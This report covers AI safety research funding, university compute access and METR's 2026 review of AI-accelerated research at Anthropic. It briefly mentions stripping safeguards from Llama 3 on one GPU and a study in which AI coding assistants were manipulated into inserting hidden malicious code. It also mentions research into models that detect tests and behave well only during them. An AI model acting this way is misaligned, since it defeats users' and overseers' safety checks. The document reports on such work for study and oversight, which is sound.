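Academics, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describe the process:

1. Applicants submitted a short outline. More than 800 did so, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. The institute judged each outline on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101.
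3. A member of staff, called a research sponsor, spent about a month helping each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals. Individual funders could also score them by their own criteria.
5. The fund chose 60 projects.

About 7% of applicants to the Alignment Project succeeded, close to the rate NSF forecast for research grants under the president's 2027 budget request. However, the project's initial application was much shorter than an NSF proposal, and more than half of the shortlisted applicants were funded.

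Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and the recommended length is 6 to 24 months, which is long enough to keep a postdoc. One grant will pay five researchers to study full time for two years whether models can tell when someone is testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany. Universities can also use the money for doctoral students, but it is not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The fund could help a professor whose existing students had lost their support, but it gives a department little reason to admit more students.

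The Alignment Project was also too slow to help a group whose grant had just ended. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute announced the winners in February 2026, although it had planned to notify applicants in November. Tham and colleagues found that much shorter gaps in funding make people leave.

Universities probably received most of the grants. The institute and its partners have described eight projects in some detail, and university researchers lead six of them. The other two belong to the ELLIS Institute and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These eight are not a random sample, and they don't show how the money was divided.

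Some of the winners are at American universities. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method meant to make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Stanford is not taking part in AI Forge, so the British-led Alignment Project is paying for safety research there that AI Forge would not fund.

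In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer, and the AI Security Institute still expected one in March, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", according to its *The Alignment Project*, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving has since left to lead Resolution, whose $160 million from Coefficient Giving is more than four times what the Alignment Project has raised. Before the Alignment Project, the institute had run two smaller schemes, each with grants of up to £200,000. One of them, for risks to society and infrastructure, supported 20 projects, as listed in the institute's *Grants*, so it cost at most £4 million.

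### What the companies can influence

OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence how the fund selects projects and only lets it support more of those that experts have already vetted. OpenAI announced the grant about three months after Irving's team had reviewed the applications, which supports this claim. The money also passes through Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity that administers the grant.

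Each funder may apply its own criteria, so the fund's rules would allow a backer more influence than OpenAI says it used. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, reserved Canada's contribution for Canadian research, and that four projects at the universities of Toronto and Alberta received C$165,000 each for a year. A company could presumably have asked for projects close to its own interests in the same way.

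Some of the fund's advisers, who help guide its research focus, also have links to companies. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported at the launch. The British government's list of advisers gives only his university post. Another adviser, the cognitive scientist Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Some advisers have no company post, and there is no sign that advisers choose individual projects.

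The rules on publication are less reassuring, because restrictions depend on the funder and the type of project. The AI Security Institute told applicants to check before releasing results. It mentioned commercially sensitive information in connection with start-ups that take venture capital, so a professor on an ordinary grant probably has little to worry about. Researchers own what they produce, but they must give the fund a worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. AI companies and their critics might therefore both get to use the results for free.

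The institute's choice of subject probably matters more than any of these links. It asked for ways to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and to design systems that don't attempt them. This research doesn't test whether a particular company's safety claims are true, so a company that paid for it would gain better methods with little risk of embarrassment.

Some of the projects could still help outside scrutiny. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on how to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect. If a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations, a tester who tries a million will most likely see nothing wrong. Better statistics would let an outsider judge how far to trust a company's clean test results. The ELLIS Institute's project is relevant to the same problem, because a model that can detect a test may behave well only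 during the test.

### British research funding in 2026

The Alignment Project is too small to make up for wider changes in British research funding. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research and one of the project's backers, received £38.6 billion for the four years from April 2026. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about 0.3% of the yearly average.

UKRI's total budget was fairly secure, but as at NSF, managers made large changes to how they divided it. UKRI moved money toward government priorities, and several of its research councils paused grant schemes in early 2026 while they made the change. The council responsible for particle physics and astronomy told researchers to prepare for cuts of around 30%. AI was one of the areas that gained, with £1.6 billion planned over the four years, but that covers AI research of every kind.

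British safety researchers therefore had better funding prospects than British astronomers, and probably better than American safety researchers applying to the NSF. But without a second round of the Alignment Project, British safety researchers would have to compete for general AI grants or seek charity funding.

### Charities and companies outside the fund

Charities now provide much more money for AI safety than the public programmes that were set up for it.

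| Source | Amount for AI safety |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million expected in 2026 |
| Alignment Project | $36 million in its only round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025 |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10 million a year planned for 2023 and 2024 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in total since late 2023 |

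The OpenAI Foundation's figure is Manifund's estimate. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, charities also contribute to the fund, and the latest grantees came from more than 100 proposals. Spread over three years, the fund's $10 million would be about $3 million a year, a tiny amount for four companies of this size.

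Coefficient Giving's commitments rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025. NSF's planned 2026 cut to all of computer science was probably between $50 million and $160 million. The NSF cut is therefore not causing AI safety as a whole to run out of money. For safety researchers at universities, who receives the charitable money and on what terms matters more.

Many university grants from charities are small. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $342,645 for Lionel Levine's alignment research at Cornell and $133,402 for a project at the University of California, Santa Barbara. A doctoral student on a typical NSF grant costs $71,500 a year, so the Cornell grant would support one student for nearly five years. By contrast, Coefficient Giving has committed about $230 million in 2026 to two nonprofits, Resolution and Redwood Research. Both can hire quickly and pay well,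 so charitable money may draw researchers out of universities and into nonprofits rather than companies.

Charities also decide faster than governments. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It told applicants that the first form should take under an hour and that they could expect a final decision within eight weeks. A decision that fast could save a postdoc's job, though the money was more for policy than for technical research.

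Company grants are less dependable. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, announced $10 million for outside research on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Five months later OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which had been responsible for the programme. Anthropic supports outside researchers mainly through free use of its models and a four-month fellowship.

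### Where the donors' money comes from

The largest donors made their fortunes in technology before they funded AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz of Coefficient Giving co-founded Facebook. Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, made his fortune at Google, whose parent company owns Google DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was a founding engineer of Skype.

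All three men also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. So did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, which is helping Astralis run its programme. The funders of much of the outside research on AI companies have therefore owned part of one of those companies.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

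These links don't show that the donors want soft research. Moskovitz and Tallinn funded work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, and it would be odd to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the subject just to protect a stake in one company. A donor who plans to give away nearly everything also has less to gain personally from a higher share price. But the charities' staff may still hope for a higher price because it would bring them larger budgets.

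The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. Almost all of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which it also controls, so a grant to someone investigating OpenAI could reduce the value of the foundation's main asset. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could make them some of the field's largest donors and create a similar conflict.

### Whether the money changes the research

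Critics worry that researchers might soften their findings to please a funder, either because a contract lets the funder block a paper or because they hope for another grant. Critics also worry that funders steer the field by choosing which questions to pay for.

Arm's-length funding, in which the donor provides the money and someone else picks the projects, addresses the first worry well. A Stanford physicist whose grant comes through a British government institute has little reason to care whether OpenAI likes the results. Arm's-length funding addresses the second worry less well. Suppose 20 professors want to study the theory of alignment, another 20 want to audit companies' safety claims, and a fund pays only for theory. The field ends up with more theory and fewer audits, even though the theorists can publish whatever they find.

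OpenAI argues for giving on the grounds that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of research, and that outsiders can try ideas that don't fit a company's plans. That is a good reason to fund conceptual work. It is also consistent with the second worry, since OpenAI has chosen to fund research that supplements its own, which is different from checking its claims. Public funders also steer research. AI Forge sets its challenges with companies' involvement, and NSF follows the priorities of whichever administration is in office. A professor with several funders is freer than one who depends entirely on any one of them.

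The best-known version of the worry is in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, tobacco companies paid for academic research that drew attention to other possible causes of lung cancer and used friendly academics to suggest that scientists still disagreed. Abdalla and Abdalla also looked up the funding of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

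This shows that such funding was common, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because tobacco companies knew their product was deadly and wanted the public to doubt it, whereas several AI companies openly say their technology could be catastrophic.

The best measurements of softened findings come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with those that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual checks on research quality did not explain the difference, so a careful reader might not have spotted a problem in an individual study. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company paying an outside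 group to test the company's model. The finding is less relevant to a pooled fund for alignment theory, where no one is judging the donor's product.

Social media research is closer to AI and offers evidence of steering. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) searched public records for links between companies and researchers who published in leading journals. Half the papers had links through earlier funding, joint work or employment, and most of these links did not appear in the papers. Research with industry links was less likely to examine the effects of platform-wide features, such as the algorithm that decides what people see. This doesn't prove that the money changed what researchers studied, because they may have chosen their topics first and attracted company money afterwards. Even then, the result for the field would be much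 the same, because company money would still have gone disproportionately to people who weren't studying the platforms' design.

In AI, researchers have mostly measured how much attention papers receive. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. Companies may simply be good at picking strong researchers, but if so, their preferences have extra influence on what the field discusses.

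The evidence gives more reason to worry about which questions researchers ask than about dishonest answers, at least when a government or charity stands between the company and the researcher. None of these studies compares the findings of AI safety papers by funder.

The Alignment Project could provide a better test. It funded 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, so 41 teams received nothing. Someone could follow both groups for several years and compare what they publish about AI companies, much as Miserocchi and colleagues compared accepted and rejected conference authors. The same data would show whether the unsuccessful researchers were more likely to take company jobs. With 101 teams, the test would detect only a large effect, and the winners were presumably somewhat stronger to begin with.

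## Computing power for university safety research

A replacement grant can keep a safety researcher at a university, but the researcher also needs compute, the processing power to train, run and study AI models. University groups had far less of it than frontier companies long before the 2025 cuts. Public schemes can reduce the shortage, but no amount of compute would let university researchers examine models that developers keep private.

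### Three levels of access

What a safety researcher can find out depends on how much of the model they can reach.

| Access | What the researcher can do | Main cost | Open to universities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Send requests and study the answers | Usage fees | Yes, on the company's terms |
| Open weights | Examine the model's internal workings, retrain it or strip out its safeguards | Chips | Yes, if the model fits on their hardware |
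| Frontier weights and training | Compare versions from different stages of training, change the data or rewards | Chips and the company's permission | Only by invitation |

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether chatbots abandon correct answers when a user objects. The student could run 20,000 short conversations through a paid interface and count how often each company's model does this. If each conversation uses 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a million tokens cost $15, the experiment costs $300, which almost any group can afford. But the student learns only how often it happens, and a company may withdraw its model before anyone can repeat the test.

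With an open-weight model, the student can look for the cause. They can record the model's internal activity when it gives in, suppress that activity and see whether the model still gives in. They can also retrain the model to flatter people more, which helps to test whether a detection method works.

Only a frontier company can trace a habit of flattery through the training of its own best model. Its researchers can check at which stage the flattery appeared, find out whether a particular reward encouraged it, and train the next version differently. More compute would let a university study larger open-weight models, but the university still could not study the training of a frontier company's best model in this way.

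### What eight chips cost

AI researchers often use servers with eight graphics processors, or GPUs. Running all eight continuously for a year uses 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 GPU-hours. Renting H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $3 an hour each would cost $210,240, or 109% of the $192,400 a year that an average NSF grant provides. With 50% overhead, the cost would be $315,360. Prices vary between providers, but even at $2 an hour and without overhead, renting the chips would take 73% of the grant's annual funding.

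A professor who supports two doctoral students on an average grant has about $33,000 a year left for everything else. The full amount would buy 11,000 GPU-hours on H100s, enough to run eight chips for about eight weeks. An Anthropic fellow with $15,000 a month for computing could buy the same amount with a little over two months of funding. Cuts to NSF did not create this difference, because the average grant was too small to close it even at the old success rate. Computing power is therefore mostly part of what draws researchers to companies.

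Many important safety experiments need very little computing power, however. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov removed the safeguards from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in 30 minutes on a single GPU, which costs $1.50 at $3 an hour. The result means that a developer who releases a model's weights cannot rely on such safeguards to prevent misuse.

Training a model from scratch costs far more. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) to test whether leaving dangerous biology out of the training data makes a model harder to misuse. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and trained on about 550 billion tokens. A standard rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the compute:

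1. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one model needs 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations.
2. An H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 57 million seconds, or about 16,000 GPU-hours.

Each model would cost about $48,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The experiment needs at least two models, one with the dangerous material and one without, so it would cost at least about $96,000, half of what an average NSF grant provides in a year. A university group with eight chips could do this in under six months if nothing went wrong and nobody else needed the chips.

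### What academics say they have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth could use H100s, then among the best chips available. The sample is small, and researchers short of chips may have been more likely to respond.

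Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what researchers could do with typical academic hardware. Interpretability researchers often use Pythia-1B, a small language model that its developers originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, with a more efficient set-up, four GPUs could train it in 18 days, using about a third of the GPU-hours. A shortage of chips often slows research rather than making it impossible, but a student who waits 18 days for each result can't try many ideas.

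The shortage is probably getting worse. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026), which NSF commissioned, concludes that the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. It advises NSF to concentrate on what researchers and students need but cannot get from their own institutions. For AI safety, that would mean large groups of recent chips, since many universities can already provide one or two of these chips.

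### The National AI Research Resource

NSF's main answer to the shortage is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers free access to computers, models and data. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, according to GovExec (2026), but NSF is now making it permanent. NSF runs it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The agencies mostly offer time on existing supercomputers. The companies include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

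Researchers at American universities and nonprofits can apply, as can start-ups with federal grants. Most of the machines are open to foreign citizens working in the United States, unlike the leadership of an AI Forge project. NAIRR Pilot (2025) sets out the process:

1. The applicant submits a proposal of up to three pages, at any time of year.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in batches that close about once a month.
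3. A committee matches the successful proposals to machines. It may offer less time than the applicant wanted, or a different machine.
4. The applicant hears within three months.

Researchers must then use their computing time within 12 months and make their results open, according to 2026 slides from the NAIRR Pilot. The process is much quicker than applying for a grant, but NAIRR provides computing time, not salaries. Its users generally already have funding from one of 11 federal agencies or a foundation. A professor whose grant has ended could therefore win time on a supercomputer but be unable to pay a student to use it.

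By about March 2025, the NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. About 40% of requests had not been approved, though some may still have been pending. By comparison, NSF expected to fund only 18% of research grant proposals that year.

The number of projects also kept growing while NSF's grants fell, so the slowdown in awards evidently did not affect public computing for AI researchers. The number had passed 620 by January 2026 (Apon 2026, *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education*) and 800 by September, according to NSF. That is 20 to 30 new projects a month throughout, if the agency counted them the same way each time.

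The amount a typical project gets is harder to determine. Early in the pilot, *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, estimated that the participating machines had the combined power of roughly 5,000 H100s. But NAIRR projects had only a small part of the machines' time, enough for about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That equals ten days of all the machines running at full speed, or about 1.2 million H100-hours. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more than six times as many operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

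The cloud provider Voltage Park nearly matched that public allocation. Its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) reports a contribution of one million H100-hours. If the two amounts were divided equally among the roughly 900 research teams and educators that NAIRR has served, each would get about 2,400 H100-hours, or eight chips for less than two weeks. The true average may be quite different, because other partners have also contributed and a class needs less than a research project. Still, 2,400 hours would be plenty to retrain a medium-sized open-weight model but far too little to train one of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

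### What NAIRR pays for and favours

Congress provided $30 million for NAIRR in fiscal year 2026, according to a summary by the University of Colorado. If NSF spent all of it on H100s at $3 an hour, it could rent 10 million GPU-hours, or about 143 eight-chip servers for a year. But some of the money has to pay for staff. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The new centre will run the website where researchers apply, help users and coordinate the companies and agencies, but it will not buy a large new machine.

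Funding for 2027 is undecided, like the rest of NSF's budget. In its 2027 request, NSF says it will take NAIRR beyond the pilot stage and asks for $81.45 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a national supercomputing centre led by TACC. The request would cut CISE's grants far more deeply than its infrastructure, so the administration is more willing to fund computing facilities than the researchers who use them. NAIRR would be more secure if it were established in law. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do this, the CREATE AI Act, by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026.

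NAIRR's priorities have also changed. NSF and the Department of Energy aimed its first call for proposals mainly at research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". AI safety was among the themes of the first 35 projects, announced in the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). NAIRR still lists interpretability, security and trust among its goals, but NSF now puts more emphasis on innovation, scientific discovery and competition with other countries.

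Safety researchers therefore have to compete with people who are using AI to identify crop pests or plan cancer treatment. One team that succeeded, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, used NAIRR to show that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output appeared normal.

The companies that supply NAIRR also have a small role in choosing who uses their machines. Reviewers judge the proposals first, but every supplier has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can choose to keep their proposals hidden from the other partners. That is a sensible protection for someone planning to expose a flaw in a supplier's model, but it means giving up the companies' chips. NAIRR publishes the title and abstract of each project it supports, so the company could still read about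 the plan before the research was finished.

### Regional hubs and a British supercomputer

In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. It will support up to ten groups of universities, state and local governments, companies and charities, or about $10 million per hub if NSF funds all ten. According to the announcement, NSF's money will pay mainly for coordination, technical staff and training, and the partners are supposed to provide the computers. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to support the participants.

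A hub could help a university that has chips but nobody to keep them running. The benefits for AI safety are less certain, because the programme is about using AI for scientific discovery. Access will also depend on location, since NSF will make only one award per state or region. If companies provide much of the hardware, safety researchers may face the same awkward relationship with suppliers as they do at NAIRR.

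Britain has taken a more direct approach by paying for large public machines. The biggest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened in 2025 and cost about £225 million. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with a processor comparable to an H100, so it is about as powerful as all the machines in the early NAIRR pilot combined. Running constantly, it could provide 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, while NAIRR projects initially received the equivalent of 1.2 million GPU-hours.

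British safety researchers will get only a fraction of Isambard-AI's time, which they share with researchers in medicine, climate and other subjects. But even 1% would be 477,000 GPU-hours a year, enough to train about 30 models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. A country can therefore do a lot for academic safety research with a small part of one large machine.

### Stronger open-weight models

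Universities may not need a frontier company's models if they can download ones that are nearly as good. This argument has become much stronger. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. By 3 December Kimi led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

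Large downloadable models let professors study behaviour that small models are too weak to show, such as pursuing a plan over many steps or recognising that they are being tested. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, so other researchers can repeat the experiment years later. These models also deserve study because anyone can download them and try to remove their safeguards.

But their size makes them expensive to run. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes up two bytes, so a trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model takes at least 25 chips, which in practice means four eight-chip servers. Renting those 32 chips at $3 an hour each costs about $2,300 a day. The professor with $33,000 left over from a grant could afford two weeks, which is enough for a carefully planned experiment but not for months of exploration.

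Researchers can reduce the memory needed by storing each number in four bits instead of 16. A trillion-parameter model then takes 500 gigabytes and fits on one eight-chip server with 640 gigabytes. However, the compressed model may behave slightly differently, which is a problem when measuring rare failures. Retraining every parameter in the usual way takes much more memory, about 16 bytes per parameter, so the same model would need about 200 H100s. Methods that train only a small number of added parameters need fewer chips, but they may not reproduce all the effects of full retraining.

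Sharing is a better solution for interpretability. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau leads at Northeastern, runs large open-weight models on central computers and lets researchers examine the models' internal workings remotely. Many groups can then use one copy of a model, so none of them has to rent 32 chips. The project uses NAIRR resources and a public supercomputer in Illinois.

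Open weights also leave out much of what happened during training. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training data and says this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A university group could retrain Kimi on hacking material and measure how easily the lost skill returns. To confirm that the filtering caused the drop, the group would also need the unfiltered version and the training data, and a company can release a model's weights without either.

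A result for an open-weight model such as Kimi may not hold for Claude or GPT, since their developers train them differently. Researchers can reduce this problem by finding a fault in several open-weight models and then looking for signs of it in private ones through a paid interface. This method works for behaviour that shows up in answers, but not for claims about a private model's internal workings, such as a statement by Anthropic or OpenAI that it found no sign of hidden goals.

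The argument for open-weight models therefore mostly holds for safety science but is much weaker for scrutiny of particular companies. Universities also rely on Mistral, Moonshot and others to keep releasing their best models, and any of these companies could stop.

### Free credits from companies

Companies also give academics free use of their models and chips. Some of this goes through NAIRR, which offers credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). Companies have run their own schemes as well, with different conditions:

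- **OpenAI's Researcher Access Program** has offered up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year.
- **Google's TPU Research Cloud** lends researchers Google's own AI chips. It expects them to publish their results or share their code, and to give Google feedback.
- **Amazon's Build on Trainium** is a $110 million programme for universities. Researchers have to use Amazon's Trainium chips and release what they develop as open source.

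A thousand dollars would pay for the flattery experiment three times, so even a small grant of credits can fund a useful paper. The same amount would buy only 333 hours on one H100, or less than two days on eight. The chip schemes can support much larger projects, but researchers may have to rewrite software they built for Nvidia's hardware, which then gives them a reason to stay with the new supplier.

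Rules on open publication make these schemes better for independence than a confidential research contract. The greater risk is that a company will not renew the credits of a researcher whose results it dislikes. Researchers can avoid some of that risk by analysing one company's model on another supplier's chips or on a public machine. Credits for a private model are harder to replace, because only the developer and its cloud partners can provide them. A group with enough grant money can pay for its own use of the model, which costs hundreds or thousands of dollars for most tests of this kind. It still needs permission for tests that break the company's terms of use.

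## Outside review of frontier companies

Credits and open weights let university researchers test how a model behaves, but some of the most important safety claims are about what happens inside a company, such as how quickly its unreleased models are improving. Outsiders can check those claims only if the company gives them access or a law requires it to. In 2026 Anthropic gave the nonprofit METR more internal data than the evaluators had expected. METR learned a great deal but could publish only part of what it learned.

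### What METR examined at Anthropic

If AI models do much of the work of building their successors, they could improve faster than anyone can assess them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
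2. The cause is plausibly AI doing more of the research, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is relevant to both conditions. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined effort was equivalent to two and a half people working full-time over that period.

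Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from both main stages of training, the compute that each area of training used, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates among the most useful evidence, because a model can help with research long before the company releases it, if it ever does.

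METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The most accessible evidence is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A rate of 1.9 means that if scores used to rise by 10 points a year, they now rise by 19.

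| METR's estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR said most of the other assumptions fit the scores about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later improvement look larger. The benchmarks alone therefore leave considerable room for doubt, and the case for a figure near two depends partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

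METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it was very unsure, and Anthropic's staff had differing views. One researcher told METR that AI assistance let people try many more ideas, while another thought hiring was the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

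### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted text, and tell readers which findings depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

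Anthropic's reason is plausible. A rival that knew which methods worked, and how well, could skip months of experiments. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing such details could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell whether narrower redactions would have protected the company as well. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees, although he thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the assessment.

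Anthropic also withdrew part of the review midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable. The check would have measured how much a frontier company actually spends on safety, which headcounts cannot do.

### The August risk report

METR's most useful finding for outside scrutiny may be a discrepancy between the public and private versions of an Anthropic document. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the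 private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", as Brinsa describes.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met it. The company based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed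 in current ones, so METR's review may have hastened the change but did not necessarily cause it.

METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May, finding that its evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It then published an updated review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

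An outsider could have criticised the survey's design without any access, but noticing what the public version of the August report left out required reading both versions.

### How independent METR is

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence and could rule out a question by withholding the data.

Donations provide most of METR's income. It has a small contract with the European AI Office and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, though it was previously open to them within limits, according to a post by Beth Barnes on the Effective Altruism Forum. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the main donors to both invested in Anthropic's first funding round. That is a much weaker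 link than a payment from Anthropic, especially as METR has many other donors. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* commitments of around $71 million over six months.

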